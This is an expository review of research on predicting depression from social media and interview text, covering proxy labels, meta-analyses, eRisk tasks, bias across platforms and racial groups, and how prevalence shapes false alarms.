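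In *Forecasting the onset and course of mental illness with Twitter data* (2017), Reece, Reagan and colleagues recruited Twitter users who reported a clinical diagnosis of depression and measured their current symptoms with a questionnaire called the CES-D. Only 105 of 147 scored above the cutoff. The other 42, or 29%, reported a diagnosis but had too few current symptoms to qualify. Many researchers use tweets that mention a diagnosis as a proxy label for depression, but these tweets also don't show whether the person is currently depressed.

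Reece and colleagues compared tweets from 105 people diagnosed with depression and 99 people who had never been diagnosed. They report that their models could distinguish the two groups, even using only tweets from before the first diagnosis, and that the models compared well with general practitioners (GPs). In an earlier review of 118 studies, unaided GPs recognised 42% of patients with depression and correctly ruled it out in 81% of those without it.

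The task was easier than a GP's because the researchers had removed diagnosed people with mild symptoms. They also treated each day of a person's tweets as a separate example, and reported splitting these examples at random between training and testing. If the same person's tweets ended up in both sets, the models could have done well partly by recognising individual writers.

*Machine learning of language use on Twitter reveals weak and non-specific predictions* (Kelley, Ní Mhaonaigh and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger and stricter test. The 1,006 participants filled in questionnaires on depression and eight other aspects of mental health, and shared a year of Twitter activity. The researchers counted words in categories such as negative emotion and first-person pronouns, trained a regression model to predict depression scores from these counts, and tested it on the 30% of participants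 they had set aside.

The model explained 2.5% of the variation in depression scores, so its typical error was only about 1% smaller than if it had predicted the average score for everyone (√(1 − 0.025) = 0.987). Age and gender with scrambled text features explained 3.9%, and using the real text features raised this to 4.5%, so most of the variation that could be predicted didn't require tweets.

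The model wasn't specific to depression either. Kelley and colleagues took the model they had trained on depression and tested how well it predicted the other questionnaires:

| Questionnaire | Variation explained by the depression model |
| --- | --- |
| Generalised anxiety | 4.1% |
| Schizotypy (unusual beliefs and experiences) | 3.5% |
| Depression | 2.5% |
| Social anxiety | 2.5% |
| Eating disorders | 1.1% |
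| Obsessive-compulsive symptoms | 1.1% |
| Apathy | 0.8% |
| Alcohol abuse, impulsivity | None |

The model trained to predict depression was somewhat better at predicting anxiety. This isn't very surprising, because people with one of these conditions often have another, and all nine questionnaire scores were correlated. A "depressed" flag from such a model would therefore mean something closer to "possibly distressed in some way".

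Kelley and colleagues compared two definitions of depression using the same people and tweets. They first trained a classifier to find participants who scored above the questionnaire's cutoff, and its AUC was 0.56. When the researchers instead defined "depressed" as having used depression-related keywords in tweets, the AUC rose to 0.83.

The second task is circular because a classifier can identify people who tweet about depression from those same tweets. Only half of these people met the clinical cutoff. The researchers add that someone who openly discusses a diagnosis is probably not one of the undiagnosed people whom screening is supposed to find.

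A better study could probably improve on 2.5%. Counting words in fixed categories is a crude method, and many participants had tweeted little. Participants also reported their symptoms at the start of the study, while the tweets covered the whole year before, so months of ordinary tweets would dilute the signs of a recent episode. However, even among the quarter of participants with the most data, the model explained only 4.3%.

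Facebook posts seem to do somewhat better. In *Head versus heart*, a study of loneliness and depression, age and gender had a correlation of 0.253 with depression scores. Adding the output of BERT, a neural language model, raised this to 0.321, increasing the variation explained from about 6% to 10%. *Natural Language Response Formats for Assessing Depression and Worry* cites a correlation of 0.39 from another Facebook study with 1,000 people, or 15% of the variation. These correlations are respectable for psychology, where single predictors rarely explain much, but they are far too low for deciding whether a particular person is depressed.

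### Proxy labels tested on real patients

Most models have never been tested this way. In *Methodologies for Monitoring Mental Health on Twitter*, Di Cara, Maggio and colleagues (2023) reviewed 119 datasets and found that only 16 had independent information about the users' mental health. Researchers had collected the other 103 by searching for keywords or phrases. Shani and Stade report that people's accounts of past depression diagnoses agree only modestly with the results of semi-structured interviews, so even a sincere statement about a diagnosis is imperfect evidence.

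In *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media* (2019), Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues measured how well a model trained on proxy labels performs on patients. They studied schizophrenia, so their figures don't apply to depression, but researchers use the same kinds of proxy for both conditions.

Researchers trained three models on Twitter data. For the first, they took 861 followers of a schizophrenia charity's account and assumed that all of them had the illness. The second used 412 people who had tweeted that they had schizophrenia. The third used 153 such people whose tweets two psychiatrists had judged genuine. The researchers trained a fourth model on patients whom clinicians had diagnosed with structured interviews, and on healthy volunteers.

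They then tested all four on 20 other patients and 9 other volunteers:

| Training label | AUC in cross-validation | AUC on the test group | Patients found (of 20) | Volunteers wrongly flagged (of 9) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Follows the charity | 0.95 | 0.20 | 2 | 5 |
| Reports a diagnosis | 0.80 | 0.38 | 12 | 7 |
| Report judged genuine | 0.85 | 0.51 | 15 | 8 |
| Clinical diagnosis | 0.76 | 0.82 | 14 | 1 |

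The model with the best validation score did worst on patients, with an AUC of 0.20. That is well below chance, so the model tended to rank the patients as healthier than the volunteers. The charity's followers probably included relatives, clinicians and campaigners, and the model had learned to rely on phrases like "mental health" and "illness". It had also learned to treat swearing as a sign of health, so it misclassified a patient who swore a lot.

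Having psychiatrists check the tweets helped, but the resulting model still flagged 8 of the 9 healthy volunteers. The psychiatrists had agreed well (kappa = 0.81), but as with DepSign, agreement between annotators didn't guarantee a label that worked outside the dataset. One patient wrote mostly about travel and hobbies, and the model classified them as healthy because it detected no mention of symptoms or struggles.

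The test included only 29 people, so the gap between the clinical and proxy models is uncertain. A rough 95% interval for the AUC runs from 0.67 to 0.97 for the clinical model and from 0.28 to 0.74 for the best proxy model. The gap may also be exaggerated, because the proxy models were trained on Twitter posts, while 99% of the patients' and volunteers' posts came from Facebook. Ernala and colleagues found that the average wording on the two sites was similar, but the change of site could still explain some of the proxy models' drop in performance. The experiment is stronger evidence that a high validation score can be meaningless than of how accurate any particular proxy is.

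This study used diagnostic interviews, unlike the depression studies by Reece, Eichstaedt, Merchant and Kelley. Birnbaum, Norel and colleagues (2020) also worked with patients in *Identifying signals associated with psychiatric illness utilizing language and images*. They collected 3.4 million Facebook messages from 223 people who had schizophrenia spectrum disorders, mood disorders or neither, and used posts from before the patients' first hospitalisation. But people who will soon be hospitalised are easier to tell from healthy volunteers than people with mild depression are.

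To test screening directly, researchers would recruit users regardless of their diagnosis and collect their posts from the weeks around a semi-structured interview. The interviewers wouldn't see the posts, and the researchers would set the model's cutoff in advance. Researchers test the PHQ-9 this way, so its accuracy could be compared fairly with the model's.

### What the meta-analyses pooled

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies, so its result depends on how those studies decided who was depressed. Phiri, Makowa and colleagues (2025), in *Text-Based Depression Prediction on Social Media Using Machine Learning*, pooled 36 studies and found a correlation of 0.63 between models' predictions and depression. They consider this solid evidence that social media text can predict depression.

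The average correlation was 0.47 in the 16 studies that used a questionnaire or formal diagnostic criteria, and 0.72 in the other 20, which relied on statements like "I was diagnosed with depression" or didn't explain their labels.

We can convert these correlations to AUCs, if we assume equally large groups with bell-shaped scores:

d = 2r / √(1 − r²), and AUC = Φ(d / √2)

Here d is the difference between the two groups' average scores, in standard deviations, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A correlation of 0.47 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.78, and 0.72 to about 0.93. The studies also differ in other ways, such as the platforms they used, so the labels may not explain the whole gap. But the gap is in the same direction as in Kelley's result, where only the label changed.

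Even 0.78 is probably too high, because when a study compared several models on the same features, Phiri and colleagues used the best result. They had to leave out 90 papers that didn't report enough information, and they didn't rate the quality of the rest because they lacked suitable guidelines. Results also varied so much between studies that the average is a poor predictor of how any one system will perform.

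The other recent meta-analysis, *Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning* (Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), reports a pooled accuracy of 0.80 for interviews, answers to open-ended questions, chat messages and text-based therapy. It excluded studies that relied only on social media text, partly because annotators often judge depression from the same posts that the model then classifies.

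Their reference standards were formal, but most were not diagnostic interviews. More than half of the 129 results they reviewed came from one collection of interviews and its offshoots. The models analysed text from these interviews, but the depression labels came from each person's own score on the PHQ-8 questionnaire.

An accuracy of 0.80 is also less impressive than it sounds, because a program can raise its accuracy by favouring the larger group. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, corrects for this, so a program that calls everyone "not depressed" scores only 0.50. Fisher and colleagues found a pooled balanced accuracy of 0.71. Only 16 studies contributed to that figure, compared with 43 for plain accuracy, so the nine-point gap may partly reflect which studies reported it. Still, 0.71 is the more informative number. It comes from text that people often produced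 in answer to questions about themselves.

### Filling in a questionnaire from someone's posts

The organisers of eRisk tried a more demanding test, in which software had to fill in all 21 items of the BDI-II on behalf of Reddit users who had also filled it in themselves. Pérez, Warikoo and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Similarity Models for Depression Severity Estimation*, describe one of the better systems. To answer the question about energy, for instance, it does the following:

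1. It picks out the user's sentences that are most relevant to energy.
2. It finds similar sentences by other users whose answers to that question it already has.
3. Each of those sentences counts as a vote for its author's answer, from 0 to 3, and the system chooses the answer with the most support.

The system then adds up the 21 answers and converts the total into a severity band. On the 2020 data, its best version assigned the correct band to half of the 70 test users. The best earlier system was right for 37%, and random guessing among the four bands would be right for 25%. The newer system's totals were off by about 9 points on average, nearly the width of a band, so a user with mild depression could easily be classed as minimal or moderate.

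It did worse on the individual questions. The same version gave the user's exact answer on about 35% of the items, or roughly 7 of 21, when random guessing would get about 5 right. None of the systems that Pérez and colleagues compared on the 2020 data got above 39%. A total can be roughly right even when most of the answers are wrong, because answers that are too high cancel out those that are too low.

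One likely problem is that people don't post about all their symptoms. The BDI-II asks about symptoms such as changes in appetite and loss of interest in sex, which many people never mention on Reddit, yet the system has to choose an answer for every item. The training examples are also noisy. If a user reported having no energy for anything, Pérez and colleagues initially labelled every sentence that user had written with that answer, then tried to filter out the irrelevant ones.

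The lab has since moved on to other tasks. *SINAI at eRisk@CLEF 2025* (2025) describes one that ran from 2023 to 2025, in which systems ranked sentences by relevance to each BDI-II symptom. These rankings could help a clinician find the important parts of a long posting history, but they don't give its author a score.

In 2025 the organisers also added a conversational pilot task. According to *DS@GT at eRisk 2025* (2025), they used real users' writings to create twelve characters, each played by a language model. Teams chatted with these characters, estimated their BDI-II scores and named up to four main symptoms. Teams could ask about symptoms the original user had never mentioned, such as poor sleep. The language model would still answer, but the answer might be made up.

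The conversational format continued in 2026, and identifying symptoms remained hard. *DS@GT ARC at eRisk 2026* (2026) reports that all teams struggled to get more than half of the key symptoms right. One version of that team's system estimated the total score better but identified symptoms less accurately, because it gave too much weight to physical complaints and too little to emotional ones. That change would make the system less useful to a clinician who wants to know what to ask about.

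### Would real conversations be enough?

Interviews provide more of the evidence that posts lack because an interviewer can ask follow-up questions. Lin used language models to score interviews with 189 people. The average of 330 automated raters' scores for each person explained 53% of the variation in PHQ-8 scores, while the Twitter and Facebook studies above explained between 2.5% and 15%. Those studies used different people and mostly older methods, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the idea that asking questions helps.

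However, nobody would normally run 330 raters, and a single rater's score depended more on the choice of language model than on the person interviewed. One person had a PHQ-8 score of 5, well below the screening cutoff of 10, but half of the 880 raters flagged them as depressed. The raters did not agree unanimously on any person.

Models with similarly good AUCs can still flag very different numbers of people. Lin compared typical versions of two models with AUCs of 0.81 and 0.80. Out of 100 people like those in the study, 30 of whom would score above the PHQ-8 cutoff, the first model would flag 24 and miss 14 of the 30. The second would flag 80 and miss only one of the 30. The two models ranked people about equally well, but their scores fell in very different parts of the scale.

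It's also unclear whether the raters were measuring depression in particular. Only 4% of them tracked depression scores significantly more closely than scores for post-traumatic stress. Scores on the two questionnaires were strongly correlated in this group, at 0.84, so even a good rater would have had trouble telling the two conditions apart. But among people below the depression cutoff, those who had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress or who talked more were more likely to be flagged than their depression scores alone would predict.

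Lin didn't test posts, and no one has directly measured how much the choice of language model matters for them. It could well matter more, because a model that reads a short post has to infer even more, including how long the symptoms have lasted and what the writer hasn't mentioned. Different models will presumably infer different things.

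## For which people and platforms does accuracy drop?

Depression classifiers tend to be less accurate on platforms other than the one they were trained on. They also work less well for some groups than for others, and the clearest evidence of this comes from a comparison of Black and White Facebook users in the United States.

### What classifiers learn besides symptoms

A classifier learns any wording that separates the labels in its training data, whether or not the wording has much to do with depression. Suppose 30% of the depressed authors in a dataset mention medication, and 3% of the others do. A mention then multiplies the odds of depression by ten, and the classifier will learn roughly that weight. On a diabetes forum, where perhaps 30% of authors mention medication whether or not they are depressed, a mention is no evidence of depression. The classifier would still multiply the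 odds by ten and produce false alarms. On a platform where people never discuss their prescriptions, it would lose this evidence and miss cases.

Forum habits and news events can mislead a classifier. If most of the posts labeled as depressed in a dataset are from 2020 and most of the others are from 2018, the classifier may treat the word "lockdown" as a sign of depression.

In *Do Models of Mental Health Based on Social Media Data Generalize?* (2020), Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze trained classifiers on proxy labels and tested them across several platforms. Performance fell substantially when a classifier trained on one platform was tested on another. They also found confounding factors that can inflate scores within a single dataset. Scores can also fall without a change of platform, as they did in the 2023 DepSign competition.

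Many studies still don't test their models on outside data. *Use and Performance of Language-based Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models*, a review of depression screening from speech and text, lists ten studies, and only four tested a model on data from a different source.

Labels can also go out of date. *Then and Now* (2022) points out that many datasets attach a single disclosed diagnosis to posts from a period that varies in length. Someone who disclosed a diagnosis in 2015 may have recovered by 2017, but their tweets from both years count as "depressed". A classifier can learn to treat a healthy person's habits as signs of illness.

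A genuine marker of depression may appear only when people write about certain subjects. Tuck, Zhu and Thompson (2026), in *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features*, randomly assigned 457 American students to write for three minutes about either the saddest or the happiest experience they could think of. In the sad stories, students with more depressive symptoms used more negative language (a correlation of 0.17) and more words like "I" and "me" (0.15). In the happy stories, neither correlation was distinguishable from zero. The evidence for a difference between the conditions was modest, with p-values just under 0.04.

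If the result holds up, it matters for social media, where cheerful posts are common. *Predicting Depression From Language-Based Emotion Dynamics* cites an estimate that 55% of Facebook status updates contain positive emotional language and 34% contain negative emotional language. A classifier could easily miss a depressed person who posts mainly about birthdays and holidays.

### Finding symptoms in sports banter

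In *Population-Level Profiling of DSM-5 Depressive Symptom Language Among Twitter Users*, Rizwan, Nabergoj and Demšar (2026) trained a classifier on sentences from ReDSM5, the Reddit dataset in which a psychologist marked the nine DSM symptoms. The classifier reached a macro-F1 of 0.90 on other sentences from the same dataset, but a test on Twitter showed that this score was badly misleading.

On tweets by people who had disclosed a diagnosis of ADHD or autism, one classifier for depressive symptoms gave confident scores to unrelated posts, including sports banter. In two small samples, only 13% and 9% of the tweets flagged by the first version of the system contained any depressive symptom.

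Much of this is due to the training data. Every training sentence expressed at least one symptom, so the classifier learned to tell symptoms apart but not to recognise sentences without any. Every test sentence also expressed a symptom, so the score of 0.90 didn't measure this weakness. The system had a separate filter for irrelevant tweets, but it let nearly all of them through.

Rizwan and colleagues improved the system by adding a language model to check whether users were describing their own recent symptoms. They also made the classifier's cutoffs much stricter. Precision rose to 48% in one sample and 59% in the other, so around half of the flagged tweets were still false alarms. Recall was 64% and 82%, respectively. These estimates are rough because they come from 150 tweets and the first author made the final decision on every label.

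Of the 50 tweets that contained a symptom, the classifier gave its highest score to a correct symptom in 40. But it couldn't handle ordinary text, which makes up most of a general platform. DepSign classifiers may have the same weakness, since even the "not depressed" posts in DepSign come from mental health forums.

The improved system's flagged tweets also included a higher share of false alarms for autistic users than for users with ADHD. In two larger samples labelled by a language model, precision was 29% for autistic users and 47% for users with ADHD in the first, and 33% and 42% in the second. In the second sample, the system also missed more of the autistic users' symptoms, with a recall of 67% compared with 86% for users with ADHD. Precision falls when symptoms are rarer in a group, so the precision gap alone doesn't prove that the system misreads autistic people's language.

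### Black and White Facebook users

*Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (Rai, Stade and colleagues, 2024) compared 434 Black and 434 White Americans, matched on age and gender, who had filled in the PHQ-9 and shared their Facebook posts.

White users with more severe depression used "I", "me" and "my" more often, but Black users' use of these words didn't vary with severity. Five themes in the posts, including self-criticism, worthlessness and feeling like an outsider, were also associated with depression only among White users.

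The researchers then trained separate models on each group's posts and tested them on both groups. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual PHQ-9 scores. The first two models used words, phrases and topics, and the other two used BERT's numerical summaries of the text.

| Text features | Training posts | Correlation, White users | Correlation, Black users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
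| Words and topics | White users | 0.392 | 0.132 |
| Words and topics | Black users | 0.204 | 0.126 |
| BERT | White users | 0.347 | 0.104 |
| BERT | Black users | 0.161 | 0.058 |

The best model explained about 15% of the variation in White users' depression scores and less than 2% in Black users'. Training on Black users' posts didn't help, so adding more Black users to a dataset may not fix the problem.

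The amount of text is an unlikely explanation, since the median was about 14,300 words for White users and 12,600 for Black users. Rai and colleagues also cite earlier research showing that the PHQ-9 measures depression similarly across racial groups.

Suppose a screening tool flags the 20% of each group with the highest predicted scores, to find the 20% with the most severe depression. If the scores follow bell-shaped distributions, the tool would find about 38% of those people at a correlation of 0.392, and about 25% at 0.132, the correlation for Black users. Picking people at random would find 20%. Because the tool flags the same share of each group, Black users would have more missed cases and more false alarms.

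Using a single cutoff for everyone could change the balance between false positives and missed cases. Black users in the study used "I" more often, whether or not they were depressed. A model that treats frequent use of "I" as a sign of depression could therefore flag more Black users who are well, while still failing to identify those who are depressed.

Two published letters criticised the study. In one, *Large language models for depression prediction*, Wang (2024) asked why the models trained on Black users' posts did better on White users, when models normally do best on the kind of data they learned from. Chance may be enough to explain that difference. With 434 people in each group, the margin of error is about 0.13. The gap between 0.204 and 0.126 is well within that margin, but the gap between 0.392 and 0.132 is far outside it.

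In *Do "Black individuals" really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, De Freitas (2024) objected that Facebook posts are a poor guide to how people talk about depression. Posts are highly public and give little context, and many people consider mental illness taboo. Black Americans may have more reason to be guarded, because depression can be linked to experiences of racism. On this view, signs of depression might instead appear in text messages, therapy or everyday conversation. De Freitas also noted that Black Americans differ greatly among themselves, for example in education and income.

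Rai and colleagues had already acknowledged part of this in their paper, writing that it was unclear whether their results applied to language in general or only to social media. They suggested that depression may not show in Black people's language, or that it may show in ways they hadn't measured, such as tone of voice or rate of speech.

It is plausible that private speech would reveal more, but De Freitas's letter contains no new data, and other evidence is mixed. *Language, Speech, and Facial Expression Features for Artificial Intelligence–Based Detection* describes a meta-analysis in which use of "I" was weakly linked to depression, about equally in public and private language. That finding concerned people in general, so it can't rule out a difference for Black people. People may also be guarded in private conversations. In *Designing Digital Mental Health Tools to Support the Needs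 of Black Adults*, 18 of 25 Black American participants were wary of discussing their experiences, particularly of racism, and some of that wariness extended to health care providers.

Both letters also argue that better language models might find signs that Rai's models missed. This is quite possible, since the study used an old version of BERT without fine-tuning, but neither letter reports testing this. If De Freitas is right about public posts, a better model would help only to a limited extent, because it can't detect what people leave out of their posts.

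### Gender, race and who gets into the data

Many datasets contain few people from some groups. *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media* (Aguirre, Harrigian and Dredze, 2021) examined two Twitter datasets, one of 950 users and one of 2,800. Half of the users in each had disclosed a diagnosis of depression. The smaller dataset, from the CLPsych competition, has tweets from 2008 to 2013, so a classifier trained on it learns from language that is now more than a decade old.

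White people and women were over-represented in both datasets, even after the researchers allowed for women's higher rate of depression. Hispanic people were the most under-represented, and the CLPsych training data had no Hispanic men.

The way researchers find users may contribute to this. Aguirre and colleagues cite research showing that Black and Hispanic people are less likely than White people to receive treatment for depression. People who have never seen a doctor about their depression are unlikely to tweet that they have a diagnosis, so researchers who search for such tweets will tend to miss them.

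When the researchers trained classifiers on the two datasets, performance differed systematically for the under-represented groups, and simple differences in representation didn't fully explain the gap. They measured performance with F1, which both missed cases and false alarms reduce, so a lower F1 doesn't show which error is more common.

One reason for caution is that each minority group was so small that the researchers had to combine them all into one. Another is that they inferred users' gender and race from the wording of tweets, with programs that were right about 82% to 83% of the time. The main analysis included only users whom these programs classified with high confidence, which may favour people whose language is most typical of their group. Inferring gender and race from some users' names gave similar results.

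Unequal errors can also distort population estimates. Aguirre and colleagues describe earlier research in which classifiers estimated higher rates of depression among Black and Hispanic people than among White people. In contrast, one large American survey had found no difference, and another had found more depression among White people. The surveys could also be wrong, but a classifier with more false alarms in one group would show a higher rate there even if the true rates were equal.

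### Other languages

Some markers of depression depend on grammar. Korean speakers often leave out pronouns when the subject is clear, so how often they say "I" may be a poor marker of depression. *Automated Speech Analysis for Screening and Monitoring Bipolar Depression* found no significant link between first-person pronouns and the severity of depression in Korean speech. But all the speakers were patients with bipolar disorder, which may also have weakened the link.

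Software may delete words from Bengali posts before a depression classifier can process them. Many Bengali speakers mix in words spelled with the Latin alphabet, such as "mon kharap" (feeling low), and Roy and colleagues found that standard text cleaning removes every such word. A comment written entirely this way would reach the classifier blank.

Roy and colleagues developed a cleaning method that keeps these words, along with emoticons and drawn-out spellings. It raised the F1 score of a simple word-based classifier from 0.706 to 0.857 and of BanglaBERT, a Bengali language model, from 0.836 to 0.862. Two other models didn't improve. The final test had only 150 comments, so the smaller gain could easily be due to chance.

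The most widely used Bengali dataset consists of English posts that people translated into standard written Bengali, so a model can score well on it without processing the informal spelling that people use online.

### People who post rarely or never

Depression can make people withdraw, and if they stop posting, a classifier has no new posts to analyze. Researchers often exclude people with too little text. Aguirre and colleagues required at least 100 tweets per person, and Rai and colleagues at least 300 words. Rizwan and colleagues kept only users with at least 20 tweets that had passed their symptom filters, which reduced the sample from 792 users to 582. The users they kept posted far more overall than those they excluded.

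These exclusions are reasonable in research, but they mean the published accuracy applies only to fairly active users. Suppose a tool finds 80% of depressed people who post enough, and a quarter of depressed users post too little to assess. Out of 100 depressed users, the tool could assess 75 and would find 60, so its sensitivity among all users would be 60%. Sensitivity would be lower still among the whole population, which includes people who don't use the platform.

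A screening tool could report that it doesn't have enough text to assess some people. If it labels them "not depressed" instead, it misses every depressed person among them. Training on DepSign could encourage that mistake, because its annotators labeled most of the posts with deleted text "not depressed".

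## How many alarms and all-clears would be wrong?

The number of wrong results depends on a screener's sensitivity, its specificity and how common depression is among the people it screens. Depression is uncommon in the general public, so even a fairly accurate screener produces more false alarms than correct ones.

WHO's *World mental health today* (2025) estimates that 5.7% of people aged 20 and over had a depressive disorder at any one time in 2021. The share was 4.7% at ages 20 to 24 and 6.5% at ages 60 to 64, so 5% is a reasonable figure for a general platform. WHO estimates that more than 10% of pregnant women and women in the year after giving birth have depression, so 10% might suit a forum for new mothers.

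Some surveys report much higher rates. *Depression Prevalence in Adolescents and Adults* (Brody and Hughes, 2025) gives 13.1% for Americans aged 12 and over, and 19.2% for those aged 12 to 19. But these figures count everyone who scored at least 10 on the PHQ-9, so they include the questionnaire's false alarms. *Patient Health Questionnaire-9 scores do not accurately estimate depression prevalence* (Levis, Benedetti and colleagues, 2020) pooled 44 studies whose participants had also had a semi-structured interview. On average, 24.6% scored 10 or more, but only 12.1% had major depression.

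### From accuracy to predictive values

Let p be the share of people who are depressed. A screener flags some people who are depressed and some who aren't:

correct alarms = sensitivity × p

false alarms = (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

The positive predictive value is the correct alarms divided by all alarms:

PPV = sensitivity × p / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

The negative predictive value is the same calculation for all-clears:

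NPV = specificity × (1 − p) / [specificity × (1 − p) + (1 − sensitivity) × p]

Data from Levis and colleagues can be used to check the formulas. If the PHQ-9's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.85 and 12.1% of people are depressed, the formulas predict that 23.5% will screen positive, close to the 24.6% who did. Most of the studies that supplied these data were also used to estimate the 0.85, so the match confirms the arithmetic but isn't independent evidence of the PHQ-9's accuracy.

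The table applies the formulas to 10,000 users. The text screener is an invented example with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.75. Its balanced accuracy of 0.725 is close to the 0.71 that Fisher and colleagues found for text from outside social media.

| Screener | Depressed users | Found | Missed | False alarms | Alarms that are right | All-clears that are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
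| PHQ-9, 5% depressed | 500 | 425 | 75 | 1,425 | 23% | 0.9% |
| PHQ-9, 10% depressed | 1,000 | 850 | 150 | 1,350 | 39% | 1.9% |
| Text screener, 5% depressed | 500 | 350 | 150 | 2,375 | 13% | 2.1% |
| Text screener, 10% depressed | 1,000 | 700 | 300 | 2,250 | 24% | 4.3% |

At 5% prevalence, people without depression outnumber those with it by 19 to 1, so even a modest error rate among them produces far more false alarms than correct ones. The share of alarms that are correct is uncertain even for the PHQ-9. Sikorski and colleagues quote 95% intervals of 0.79 to 0.89 for its sensitivity and 0.82 to 0.87 for its specificity, which would put that share anywhere from 19% to 26%.

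A false alarm here is a flagged person who wouldn't meet the criteria for depression in an interview. Some of these people may still be anxious, grieving or just short of the criteria, and might welcome help.

Some correct alarms flag people who already know they are depressed. In Brody and Hughes's survey, 39.3% of those who scored 10 or more had received counselling or therapy in the past year. If the same were true of the 350 depressed people the text screener finds, only about 212 of its 2,725 alarms, or 8%, would identify a depressed person who hadn't recently had therapy.

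### Why an all-clear means less than it seems

At 5% prevalence, the text screener's all-clears are right 97.9% of the time. A program that gave everyone an all-clear without processing any posts would already be right 95% of the time.

A better way to judge an all-clear is by how much it changes someone's risk. It multiplies the odds of depression by

(1 − sensitivity) / specificity = 0.30 / 0.75 = 0.4

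Before screening, an average user has a 5% risk of depression (odds of 1 to 19), and an all-clear lowers that risk to about 2%. However, 150 of the 500 depressed users would also receive an all-clear.

People who choose to check their own posts probably have a higher risk of depression than the average user. Someone who does so after weeks of low mood and poor sleep might have a 50% chance of being depressed. The same all-clear would lower that chance only to 29%, so it would be a poor reason not to see a doctor.

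### Scanning many posts

The earlier example with 20 posts assumed that a classifier wrongly flags 10% of posts. A much lower error rate still causes trouble over a long posting history. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 2% of posts by people who aren't depressed. If its errors are independent, the chance that a healthy person with 200 posts gets at least one flag is

1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ = 98%

A history of 200 posts isn't unusual. In the Twitter dataset that *SERCNN* (2022) uses, the median user has 154 posts, which would give a 96% chance of a false flag. Three-quarters of the users have at least 49 posts, which would give at least a 63% chance.

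If a platform treated a single flagged post as an alarm about its author, and everyone had 200 posts, about 9,330 of the 9,500 healthy users would be flagged. Even if the classifier also flagged all 500 depressed users, only 5% of the alarms would be right, which is no better than picking people at random. To flag only 5% of healthy users over 200 posts, the classifier could wrongly flag no more than about one in 3,900 of their posts.

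In practice, errors tend to cluster on certain people. In the most extreme case, they all fall on the same 2% of users and nobody else gets a false flag. Milder clustering spares far fewer people. If the classifier wrongly flags 11% of posts by one user in ten and 1% of everyone else's, the average is still 2%, but 88% of healthy users get at least one false flag.

Requiring several flagged posts before raising an alarm prevents most false alarms caused by random errors. With a minimum of ten flagged posts out of 200, fewer than 1% of healthy users would trigger an alarm if errors were independent. In the example where the classifier wrongly flags 11% of posts from some healthy users and 1% from the rest, about 10% of healthy users would trigger one, nearly all of them people whose writing style leads to false flags. Collecting more posts doesn't help these people, because the same error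 recurs. A higher minimum also misses more depressed people, especially those who seldom post.

Early-detection systems also process posts as they arrive and can't withdraw an alarm. *Psychiatric Scale Guided Risky Post Screening for Early Detection of Depression* (2022) points out that one gloomy post can trigger an alarm, although people without depression also have low moments. It proposes keeping a short queue of a user's riskiest and most recent posts and judging them together. This reduces the effect of any single post, but it may not fully protect people who post a lot from false alarms, since the gloomiest few of 2,000 posts will usually look worse than the gloomiest few of 50.

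### Benchmarks have too many depressed people

The annotators labelled 72% of DepSign's posts moderately or severely depressed. In the first eRisk test on depression, 52 of 401 users (13%) were depressed. The invented text screener would seem to perform very differently on these mixes, even with its sensitivity and specificity unchanged:

| Where the mix comes from | Share depressed | Alarms that are right | All-clears that are wrong |
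| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DepSign posts | 72% | 88% | 51% |
| First eRisk test users | 13% | 29% | 6% |
| General public | 5% | 13% | 2% |

A developer who tested a tool on a mix like DepSign's could accurately report that 12% of its alarms were wrong, but that share would rise to 87% if a platform used the tool on the public.

Published averages have the same problem. Fisher and colleagues report a pooled precision of 0.78, meaning that about 78% of alarms were right. Their pooled recall of 0.76 and balanced accuracy of 0.71 imply a specificity of about 0.66. At 5% prevalence, only about 11% of alarms would be right with that recall and specificity. This estimate is rough because each pooled figure comes from a different set of studies.

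Sensitivity and specificity can also change when a tool moves from a benchmark to the public. A classifier trained on DepSign's mental health forums might rule out posts about cooking more easily, or it might flag them by mistake, as Rizwan and colleagues' symptom classifier did with sports banter.

### When a severe case is called moderate

A system that sorts people into three levels can detect that someone is depressed and still get the severity badly wrong. The next table splits the text screener's results at 5% prevalence into three levels. The split is invented and, for simplicity, leaves out mild depression.

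| True level | Output: not | Output: moderate | Output: severe | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not depressed | 7,125 | 2,280 | 95 | 9,500 |
| Moderate | 135 | 225 | 40 | 400 |
| Severe | 15 | 35 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 7,275 | 2,540 | 185 | 10,000 |

If moderate and severe both count as depressed, the screener finds 85 of the 100 severely depressed users. But it labels only 50 of those 85 severe. The other 35 are labelled moderate, which makes them partial misses. If a service phones people labelled severe and sends a leaflet to everyone else who is flagged, those 35 get the leaflet.

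The "severe" label is also wrong for most of the people who receive it. Of these 185 people, 50 are severely depressed, 40 are moderately depressed and 95 aren't depressed.

Quadratic weighted kappa gives the same penalty for calling a severe case moderate as for the reverse, although the first error could be far worse in a screening service. Chen, whose symptom-counting systems missed most of the severe posts, recommends that researchers report the direction of errors as well as their size. They could do this by giving the recall for each severity level, or by calculating an expected penalty that counts some errors more heavily than others.

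### Choosing a threshold

Most classifiers score each person or post and flag those above a threshold, which involves the same trade-off as the PHQ-9's cutoff. Choosing a threshold means deciding how many false alarms to accept to avoid one missed case.

The table shows the choice for the PHQ-9, using Negeri and colleagues' accuracy figures and 10,000 people, 5% of them depressed. Each false alarm counts as one unit of harm, and the last three columns give the total harm under different assumptions about how harmful a missed case is.

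| Cutoff | Missed cases | False alarms | Cost if a miss costs 5 | Cost if a miss costs 20 | Cost if a miss costs 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 10 | 4,465 | 4,515 | 4,665 | **5,465** |
| 10 | 75 | 1,425 | 1,800 | **2,925** | 8,925 |
| 15 | 240 | 380 | **1,580** | 5,180 | 24,380 |

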